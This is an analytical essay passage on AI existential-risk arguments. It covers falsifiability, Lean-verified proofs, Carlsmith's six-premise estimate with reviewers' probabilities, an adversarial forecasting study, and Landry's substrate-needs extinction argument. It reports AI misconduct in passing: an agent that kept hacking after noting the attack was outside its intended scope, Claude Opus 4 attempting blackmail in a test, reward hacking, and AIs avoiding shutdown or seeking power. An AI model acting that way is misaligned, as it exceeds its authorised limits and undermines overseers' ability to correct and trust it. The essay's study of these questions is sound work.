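The way to avoid this circularity is to define the target before looking at the outcome. Courts do this in negligence cases, where they ask what a person could have known at the time. Whether an AI system is aligned then doesn't depend on whether it happens to cause harm.

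The charge of circularity holds against loose uses of "misalignment", but some organizations already follow Großmann's rule. He notes that recent definitions from OpenAI and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, count unauthorized or deceptive behavior as misalignment whether or not it does harm. METR used the word for a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had to infer intention from the damage in that case, because one of the AI agents involved had noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" and continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same.

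Fixing a target in advance is harder when the target is human values in general. Values differ between people and change over time, and Großmann points out that AI systems may help to change them. If years of contact with AI agents make people more comfortable with machines acting on their own, the agents will have influenced the standard people use to judge them. Never changing the standard would avoid this influence, but the standard would go out of date. Developers could reduce the problem by fixing a target for each assessment and giving reasons whenever they revise it. This would not remove the AI's influence, but it would stop anyone from changing the verdict on an old system by rewriting its target.

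Großmann's own larger argument also requires judging alignment separately from harm. He claims that even aligned systems can cause serious harm when many of them interact with one another and with institutions, which would be impossible by definition if harm were proof of misalignment. His evidence includes a study by Shen and colleagues of models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. Organizations of several such models met business goals better than single models did, but scored worse on ethics. Großmann admits that neither this study nor the similar ones he cites showed that the individual systems were fully aligned to begin with. A critic could therefore say that they never were, but unless the critic has tested each system individually, this infers misalignment from the bad outcome, which is the mistake Großmann describes.

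### Is the argument for doom unfalsifiable?

A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Unfalsifiability is related to circularity, because people who defend an unfalsifiable theory interpret each new observation by assuming that the theory is true. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of this in an essay on their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founders have a stake in the dispute, since their critics say that Mechanize's work will destroy the world, but the charge still deserves an answer.

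Yudkowsky and Soares hold that current training methods give AI motives that are alien to people and almost impossible to predict, and that a powerful enough AI will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues reply that millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their book that friendly words reveal little about a model's motives, because developers train models until they produce such words. The critics say that one could dismiss any evidence this way. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe it without some specific sign.

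Yudkowsky and Soares do point to signs. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in a test, for example, and xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". They write that the cases look just like what their theory of alien drives predicts. Probability theory limits how they can use such cases. For a theory $H$ and a possible observation $E$,

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E).$$

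A person's confidence in a theory today must equal the average of what it would become after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance, thinks misbehavior is 80% likely to turn up, and would raise the 50% to 60% if it did. They would then have to lower it to 10% if no misbehavior turned up, because $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. Anyone who counts bad behavior as evidence for a theory must, to be consistent, count its absence as evidence against it, so Yudkowsky and Soares can say friendly behavior is weak evidence but not that it is no evidence.

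The same standard applies to their critics. S.K. points out that no existing AI could take over or survive without people, so even one with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. If so, both sides expect today's chatbots to be mostly harmless, so their harmlessness is weak evidence for either side. Barnett and colleagues also say the misbehavior in the book is human, not alien, since Hitler was a real person. But people have done so many terrible things that nearly any misbehavior by a language model will resemble something human. S.K. offers GPT-4o's strange preoccupation with spirals as a counterexample. To make their theory testable, Barnett and colleagues would have to say in advance what would count as alien.

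The label also may not matter for safety. S.K. observes that if AI systems do have human drives, keeping them safe might be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argues that a single person with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous simply because they had preferences that others do not share.

### Logic, evolution and advance predictions

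Another reader on the forum rejects the demand for evidence altogether, arguing that if the nature of a future system logically implies a danger, it is silly to reply that nobody has observed the danger yet. This is right when an argument's premises are secure. Turing, for example, did not need to test any programs. But the case for doom has premises about what training does to neural networks. Nobody can establish those by logic, just as von Neumann could not use logic to determine whether averages add up in groups that nobody had observed.

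Yudkowsky and Soares support their main premise by arguing that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection changes only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

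A forum commenter replies that developers can have access to every connection in a network without having fine control over the result. Developers choose a fairly simple measure of success and a simple rule for updating the network, and those instructions would easily fit into DNA. This reply weakens the critics' objection but does not show that the original analogy is sound. Both sides predict how closely an AI's motives will match its training by comparing AI with living things, and experiments on AI systems would be better evidence than either comparison.

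A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a theory when the rival theory does not make the same prediction. One commenter recalls a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles and kept collecting the reward. Researchers knew long before the current debate that AI systems exploit badly designed rewards. When a modern model does so, it confirms something both sides believe, and Barnett and colleagues themselves list such behavior among the most plausible future risks.

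Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is falsifiable in principle, because a superintelligence built with present methods that left people unharmed would refute it. But that test comes too late to be useful, since everyone would be dead if the theory were right. Barnett and colleagues instead ask what the theory predicts about systems that exist before then, which is a fair demand to make of anyone who claims near certainty. Their objection does not show that the theory is false, and a danger can be worth guarding against even if it is far less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

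S.K.'s suggestion that an AI will not rebel until it can win points to a possible repair. If the suggestion is true, models that can tell a test from real use should behave worse when they believe nobody is watching and they could get away with misbehaving. This difference should grow as models become more capable. The view that developers can fix problems one version at a time implies that it should shrink. Researchers can measure the difference in systems still too weak to threaten everyone, provided both sides agree beforehand on what counts as misbehavior.

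## Proof checkers and reviewers who put a number on each premise

Critics found most of the mistakes in these arguments because they happened to read them closely. There are more systematic ways to check. If an argument is a proof, a computer can verify every step. If it rests on uncertain claims about the future, reviewers can each give every premise a probability, then compare their numbers to see where they disagree.

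### What Lean verifies

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013. The user supplies definitions, a theorem and its proof, all in Lean's formal language. Many of the definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library that covers much of ordinary mathematics. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step of the proof follows by the rules of logic. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor, a student or an AI wrote the proof.

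The kernel does not check whether a definition matches what people mean by a word. Lean accepts this theorem, for example:

```lean
def Superintelligent {System Method : Type}
    (defeats : System → Method → Prop) (s : System) : Prop :=
  ∀ m, defeats s m

def Safe {System Method : Type}
    (defeats : System → Method → Prop) (s : System) : Prop :=
  ∃ m, ¬ defeats s m

theorem no_safe_superintelligence {System Method : Type}
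    (defeats : System → Method → Prop) (s : System)
    (h : Superintelligent defeats s) : ¬ Safe defeats s :=
  fun ⟨m, hm⟩ => hm (h m)
```

Here `defeats` can be any relation between systems and methods of controlling them. A system counts as superintelligent if it defeats every method, and as safe if there is some method it does not defeat. The last line is the whole proof. If a superintelligent system were safe, there would be a method `m` it does not defeat, but by definition it defeats every method, including `m`. The theorem is true, but as an argument about AI it is circular, because the definition of superintelligence already contains the conclusion.

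Lean has a command that lists the axioms a proof depends on, so readers can see if an author has declared the hard part to be an axiom. For this theorem the list is empty, because the contested assumption is in a definition. Somebody still has to read the definitions. A few lines of definitions are much easier to check than thousands of lines of proof, but checking them takes some expertise. For instance, Mathlib defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula may not behave as a reader of textbooks would expect.

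### Which mistakes a proof checker would catch

Writing the published impossibility arguments in Lean would have exposed some of their errors. Van Rooij and colleagues would have had to choose one meaning for the symbol $\mathcal{D}$. If they had stated the theorem for every distribution, readers would easily have seen that it was not specifically about people. If they had stated it only for human behavior, the proof would have failed at the step that uses data from the Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Yao's proof that safe networks take up no volume would also have failed, unless Yao had listed its false claim about small changes to the weights as a hypothesis.

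Formalizing von Neumann's theorem would clarify the dispute about it without ending it. Anyone writing a Lean version would have to decide whether the rule about averages defines the quantity $R+S$ or is an assumption about it, which is the point on which Dieks disagrees with Mermin and Schack. Lean would accept either version, but checking the proof would not settle which one von Neumann meant or whether hidden variables have to obey the rule.

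A proof checker would settle almost none of the disputed points in Alfonseca and colleagues' argument. Mathlib already contains proofs of Turing's halting theorem and Rice's theorem, and the HaltHarm argument follows from them with little extra work. CSER disputed only the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. That depends on what engineers will build, which no formal proof can show.

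Amazon Web Services faced a similar gap between a proof and a product when it used Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, its engineers write a model of the software in Lean and prove security properties of the model. They then test whether the real code matches the model by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results. Researchers could test a theorem about an existing AI system in the same way, but not a theorem about all future superintelligences, because those systems don't exist yet.

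### The computer-checked proofs of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. An unreleased model had needed less than four days, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. OpenAI had put its results into Lean, a proof checker. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted progress on related problems from a project with Levent Alpöge. Computational Complexity reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge had Lean-verified proofs of the three results they made public, and were holding back another because Lean had not finished verifying it.

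A formal statement is easiest to trust when the people who wrote it had no proof to defend, and so no reason to bend the definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Loeffler and Stoll offered no proof of it, and mathematicians can check any later proof against that statement. Impossibility theorems about AI lack this advantage, because whoever proves a theorem about control usually chooses the definition too. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis states, but "control" has no such agreed meaning, and Yampolskiy alone distinguishes four kinds.

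Lean also checks only what is in the file. When OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean version, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the result was narrower than the one the company had first announced. A person had to compare the result with the announcement, because Lean can't assess how much of a famous problem a theorem solves.

### Carlsmith's six premises

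Most arguments about AI risk cannot be formalized in Lean, because their premises are about machines that do not exist yet, companies and governments. The best-documented attempt to check such an argument premise by premise began in April 2021, when Joe Carlsmith released a report on whether AI systems that seek power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He argued that alignment may be difficult enough, and the temptation to use unsafe systems strong enough, for people to lose control. He did not argue that alignment is impossible.

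The report is about systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. They also make plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith gave each of his premises a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

1. **Timelines:** it will become possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 (65%).
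2. **Incentives:** people will have strong reasons to build them (80%).
3. **Alignment difficulty:** systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. **High-impact failures:** some systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. **Disempowerment:** this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
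6. **Catastrophe:** the loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95%).

The probability that all six are true is the product:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051.$$

Carlsmith called his result of about 5% unstable. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises in his note.

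A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought its original estimate was overconfident, because giving disaster a 5% chance means being 95% confident that it won't happen.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review Carlsmith's report and published twelve of the reviews, many with his replies. In its instructions, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked for probabilities, which it considered better than words like "plausible" even when rough, and offered reviewers a call with Carlsmith. The process was unusually open, since journal referees usually work in secret, but Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and also chose the reviewers.

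In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The table shows their answers next to his own and those of the nine reviewers who put a number on every premise.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
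|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
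| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The other three reviewers skipped or merged some premises. Nate Soares of MIRI arrived at 77% or more, the philosopher David Wallace at 2%, and an anonymous computer scientist at less than 0.001%.

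The individual reviewers in the table, excluding Thorstad, differ by less than a factor of two on Incentives and on Catastrophe. On each of the other four premises, the highest figure is between 3.6 and nine times the lowest. Moderate disagreements on individual premises can become a large disagreement when the figures are multiplied. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner differ by at most a factor of five on any premise, but the products of their six figures are about 44% and 0.5%, a factor of more than 80.

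The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about Timelines, Incentives and Alignment difficulty. Their total was still low because they mostly expected people to notice and correct the later failures. A proof that nobody can align such systems would raise Alignment difficulty to 100%. If nothing else changed, Carlsmith's 2021 total would rise from 5% to about 13%, and the product of the superforecasters' medians would stay below half a percent. In practice, such a proof should also make people more worried about the later premises. But someone who expects society to catch dangerous systems in time could accept the proof and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

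Thorstad, a philosopher, gave the most extreme figures. He wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for so many goals that very different AI systems would all seek it. His later paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to mathematical versions of this idea. Even a correct theorem that power helps with most goals would not prove that trained systems will pursue power, or pursue it far enough to disempower humanity.

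In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel and Carlsmith discovered that they meant different things by "planning", so they had partly been giving probabilities for different claims. One version of the Go program AlphaGo simulates possible continuations before it moves, and plays better the longer it searches. A stripped-down version picks a move in a single pass through its network. Garfinkel did not think the stripped-down version plans in the way people do. Carlsmith thought a large enough network might run something like a simulation inside that single pass, and he counted this as planning. They ended up discussing "Ben-planning" and "Joe-planning" as separate concepts.

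### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Soares had given his estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, using a shorter version of the argument with three premises. He assigned them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought even that was probably too low, because he had not fully allowed for the "multi-stage fallacy".

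The name comes from Yudkowsky. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, lists the three mistakes it covers. People do not adjust the probability of each stage enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. They forget other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who divides a story into enough stages can make it look unlikely. For instance, if six estimates are each 10% too low, their product is about half what it should be, since $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$.

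Several reviewers gave the premises probabilities that multiply to less than the overall risk they estimated or expected. Garfinkel had expected a couple of percent and was surprised when his multiplied to 0.4%. He accepted that the number of stages might have biased the result downward, and Carlsmith agreed. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, partly to allow for this bias. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%.

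The superforecasters' gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a product of medians can differ from the median of people's own products even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 90% and 30%, another gives 30% and 90%, and the third gives 30% and 30%. Both medians are 30%, so their product is 9%. But the three people's own products are 27%, 27% and 9%, so the median of those is 27%, three times as high.

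When a multiplied estimate differs from a direct one, either could be wrong. People also make the opposite error, the conjunction fallacy, when they judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made this point while defending a five-stage estimate in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He gave the stages of a catastrophe probabilities of 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. He said he had explicitly assumed the earlier stages when estimating each one.

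Harms replied that this was not enough. He thought that Bentham's Bulldog had fallen back on vague uncertainty at each stage instead of imagining a world in which the earlier safeguards had failed. He showed that the same habit could produce an alarming answer. If humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and 99% feels like a reasonable guess for each year, the chance of surviving all of them is only 37%.

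The bias therefore depends on which outcome people divide into stages. Carlsmith listed what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Soares and Lifland suggested listing instead what has to go right for humanity to survive, and a long list of those conditions would lower the estimated chance of survival. As in the dispute about who bears the burden of proof, the result favors whichever outcome people treat as the default.

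Carlsmith tried a version of his argument with three premises, giving them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He also rewrote the premises as reasons to expect a good outcome and got about 95%. These are weak tests, because he deliberately kept his figures consistent across versions. A more informative test would ask one group to estimate the chance of catastrophe in stages and another group to do the same for survival. If the two answers added up to much less than 100%, the method would be distorting at least one of them.

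He also warned that using fewer premises can hide how many claims an argument depends on. He noted that his six premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, for which he would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate.

Reviewers can also give a range instead of a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness. In its example, you have seen a star on one side of a die, and three other sides may or may not have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. A reviewer who reports both figures does not have to invent one in between. But ranges become very wide when people multiply them, as in Carlsmith's 1% to 40%.

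### Eight weeks of argument

Published reviews show what people disagree about, but reviewers may never have to answer each other. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to make people who disagree do so. In its first attempt, a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters discussed several threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. But one participant commented under Carlsmith's 2023 post that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their own group.

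*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more intensive study that the institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended some of them.

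The project lasted eight weeks. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk and could question experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

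Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of them and studied four in depth.

| Question | Skeptics' median | Concerned participants' median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
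| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

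The concerned participants' median estimate was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the discussions.

The definition of existential catastrophe required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so some of the gap might have come from disagreement about whether a few survivors could rebuild. But the two medians were still 31 percentage points apart on the question about 60% of humanity dying, which does not depend on rebuilding.

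### Why they did not agree

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against poor engagement as the cause, because participants could summarize the other side's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average.

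As an example of a good crux, they describe a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A concerned person who starts at 25% would drop to 6.2% after a "yes" and rise to 29.7% after a "no". At least half of the participants in each group had a question about this informative or better. The two groups usually had different questions, so answering one group's would often not change the other group's estimates. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and skeptics from new lethal technologies or AI systems caught seeking power.

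Expectations about the long term explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought very powerful AI was likely this century and saw a substantial chance that it would eventually do great harm. The concerned group expected the danger mostly before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the next thousand years. The skeptics also expected AI to take longer to far surpass people at everything and thought it less likely to develop goals that lead to extinction. They were more confident that society would respond and that killing everyone would remain difficult.

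These differences reflected more general views about how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that it usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction. Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future, and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. An impossibility theorem about AI is the kind of argument they distrust, so even a formally verified one might not persuade them much.

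The study was small, and its organizers chose people because they disagreed, so it cannot show how often discussion changes minds generally. The concerned participants also put in less than half as many hours as the others. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on various subjects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, and 24% that nobody's had. The other 41% or so said it was complicated, often because both theories had become more precise. By that standard, the AI study was not a failure, since it replaced a general disagreement about risk with specific ones about timing and society's response.

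Rapid progress in AI has not settled the matter either. In the 2022 tournament, experts predicted that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters predicted 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Rosenberg and colleagues had already found that progress in many capabilities was not a strong crux, because a skeptic can accept that AI is improving quickly and still doubt that it will seek power or escape correction. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence.

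## How one outsider's impossibility argument was received

A foundation recruited a dozen reviewers for Carlsmith. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design from outside AI safety, had no such help when he argued that AGI must eventually cause human extinction. His main advocate is Remmelt Ellen, who was running AI safety research programs when he received a draft from Landry. Ellen disliked its ambiguous prose and kept putting it aside, then questioned Landry for three hours on a call. Some of the answers made sense to him, but others sounded like "a word salad". After probing the argument for a year and a half, Ellen accepted it and set out to explain it to other researchers.

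### The five premises

Ellen sets out the argument in *The Control Problem*, which depends on an unusual definition of AGI. Ellen uses the term for machinery that no longer needs people to run, repair or replace any of its parts, so a fully automated economy would count. "Safe" means only that the machinery does not wipe out humanity. The argument has five steps:

1. **Self-maintenance.** Hardware wears out, so machinery that lasts without people has to make its own replacement parts. It must run mines, chemical plants and chip factories, and maintain the conditions they need.
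2. **Different needs.** Human bodies depend on constant chemical reactions at around room temperature. Computer hardware is useful because it hardly reacts at such temperatures, and making it takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals.
3. **Selection.** Parts and code vary, and all of them affect their surroundings. Variants that happen to create conditions in which more of their kind get made will become more common, even if nobody intends it.
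4. **Limited control.** To prevent this, the machinery would have to detect its own effects, predict where they lead and correct the harmful ones. It can do so for only a small fraction of them, while selection acts on them all.
5. **Extinction.** The environment therefore drifts toward what the machinery needs and away from what people can survive. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

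Ellen calls this process "substrate-needs convergence" to distinguish it from instrumental convergence, in which an AI seeks power as part of a plan. In substrate-needs convergence, the machines could all start out with friendly goals. Ellen compares the process to infection with *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes rats like the smell of cat urine. A cat then eats the rat and becomes the parasite's new host. The rat's much greater intelligence does not protect it from the parasite.

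*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, examines a better-known argument of this type, made by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Landry's argument does not require such drives, so showing that developers can prevent them would not refute it.

### A danger or a certainty?

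Mitchell, a commenter on LessWrong, thought Ellen had described a real danger but weakened the case by calling it inevitable. Mitchell argued that machines could, for instance, use the rest of the solar system and leave Earth alone. Ellen replied that this was like expecting an invasive species to decide to leave Australia, and that some machines would stay and would be enough to kill everyone.

Mitchell then gave examples of creatures that resist temptation. Parents toilet-train their children, and India's Hindu majority has long refused to eat cows. Mitchell suggested that an AI could have a similar instinct against pollution, and a society of AIs a similar taboo. Ellen answered that children depend on adults and have evolved to listen to them, and that a child who refuses to use the toilet does not end civilization. Ellen also pointed out that cows need almost the same environment as people,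 and argued that restraint among self-sufficient machines would have to be nearly universal, because any group without it could keep expanding. Ellen then declined to answer any more counterexamples and asked critics to go through the argument step by step.

These replies identify relevant differences, but they also change what Ellen has to prove. If restraint can last for generations among people, selection does not always defeat it, so Ellen needs evidence that selection would defeat it among machines. Mitchell pointed out that alignment research aims to give AI by design what children have from evolution, and that engineers can install many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ellen replied that such redundancy works for aircraft software because engineers know what has to stay safe and conditions are fairly stable, whereas learning machinery would keep changing in ways the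 original safeguards' designers had not foreseen. This is a good objection to fixed safeguards, but a weaker one to safeguards that improve along with the machinery.

A physicist suggested that "super good error correction code" would solve the problem. Selection needs variation, and such codes can make copying errors in software extremely rare. Ellen thought the physicist had missed what error correction involves in practice. Perfect copies of hardware are not feasible, and a system that learns changes its own code even without copying errors. Error-correcting codes also cannot determine whether a correctly copied program is harming the atmosphere.

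Another critic observed that failures in a semiconductor factory do not build up until everyone there is dead, because people and automated systems notice and correct errors. Ellen's answer is one of the strongest parts of the case. Factories are reasonably safe for people partly because they need people. If a factory killed too many workers, the rest would refuse to work there, and such factories also depend on supplies from a large part of the human economy. Machinery that could do without people would be free of this constraint, so only deliberate control could keep it safe. That is a good reason to worry about full automation, though it does not show that deliberate control would fail.

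Alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the example of having a child, which most people find acceptable even though nobody can predict the long-term consequences. Ellen replied that a child has the same physical needs as other people and stops growing at adult size. If that is the relevant difference, unpredictability alone does not make something unsafe, and theorems about unpredictability cannot establish the conclusion without the premises about physical needs and selection.

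Mitchell concluded that the argument showed at most that the problem was unsolvable in practice. Ellen responded that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may be true, but it does not support the claim that safety is impossible.

### Why control is the crucial premise

The self-maintenance premise is close to a definition, and it limits the argument's scope. An AI that depends on people for its chips or electricity is not AGI in Ellen's sense, however intelligent it is, so people could avoid the predicted outcome by never automating the whole supply chain. The premise about different needs is true of manufacturing, but a furnace can be hot inside while the town around it stays habitable, and computers already run in offices where people work. Selection will occur wherever parts vary and pass on their differences. Even if all of this is true, people could still survive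 if the machinery's control were good enough.

Ellen states the right test, which is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. Ellen argues that it does not, because control signals are a tiny share of all the physical signals in the environment and that share shrinks as a system grows more complex. But a thermostat also responds to almost nothing that happens in a room, and it keeps the temperature steady because it measures the one quantity that matters and can change it faster than the weather does. To show that control will fail, Ellen would have to show that harmful drift happens faster than it can be corrected.

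Cancer is a case of selection working against control. Cells that divide too fast outcompete their neighbors, and the body has to suppress them. It usually succeeds for decades but often fails in the end, which gives Ellen's side some support. But whales have far more cells than people and do not get proportionally more cancer, apparently because large animals evolved better defenses, so control does not have to weaken as a system grows. Ellen could reply that evolution favored those defenses because they helped whales reproduce, whereas safeguards that protect people would only slow the machines down, so selection would remove them. Whether selection would remove these safeguards depends on how well other safeguards protect them.

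The claim that extinction is certain in the long run also depends on rates. If $p_t$ is the chance of catastrophe in year $t$, given that none has happened before, the total chance after $n$ years is

$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

A constant extinction risk of 1% a year gives a 99.3% chance of extinction within 500 years, while a constant risk of one in a million a year gives 0.05%. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the chance of extinction never reaches 10%, even over infinite time. Extinction becomes certain only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, and even then it might take longer than the Sun will last.

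Ellen wrote that "long term" means infinite time in theory but decades to centuries in practice, so the argument needs an estimate of how fast machines would evolve. Ellen gave three reasons to expect them to evolve faster than living things: they copy code almost instantly, they can build parts in days or months, and they would start with software people had already written. But when a reader asked about rates under *Deconfusing AI and Evolution*, a post from July 2025, Ellen replied that the calculations were "above my paygrade". Landry's figure of 500 years therefore came without a calculation that readers could check.

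Ellen tried to put the burden of proof on critics, who would first have to show that the forces of selection were simple enough for the machinery to model. That demand may be reasonable for a company that wants to build such machinery. But Ellen and Landry claimed that nobody could ever control it, and a critic can doubt that claim without knowing how to control the machinery.

### Christiano's light reading

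Christiano read one of Landry's essays, which Ellen had linked to support the claim that safety is impossible. He said that he had read it only lightly and did not intend to go further. He thought the whole scientific community would "probably consider this writing to be crankery", though he allowed that this might reflect a blind spot in that community.

Christiano gave several reasons. Landry wrote that it was "100% possible to know" that aligning AGI was "100% impossible", which Christiano thought would be an exaggeration even about perpetual motion machines. Landry also called his reasoning a proof, although it was informal and the essay did not contain all of it. One passage relied on an "IM triple", a term the essay did not define and Christiano could not find by searching.

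The essay also relied on the prestige of famous theorems. Landry compared his technique to Galois theory, which mathematicians use to show that no general formula of a certain kind solves fifth-degree equations. He also invoked Gödel, the halting problem and Rice's theorem. Christiano knew this mathematics and said he was very interested in an impossibility argument of that type. But he thought the theorems served "at best" as an allegory, because Landry had not shown how any of them applied to AGI.

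Most of these are signs that an argument may be bad rather than mistakes in it. They justified Christiano's decision to stop reading, since his time was limited and the essay contained no step he could check. They could not show that Landry was wrong, and Christiano did not claim that they did. The essay did not state its premises about self-maintenance and selection clearly enough for him to assess, so other readers can learn little about those premises from his verdict.

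### Ellen's reply

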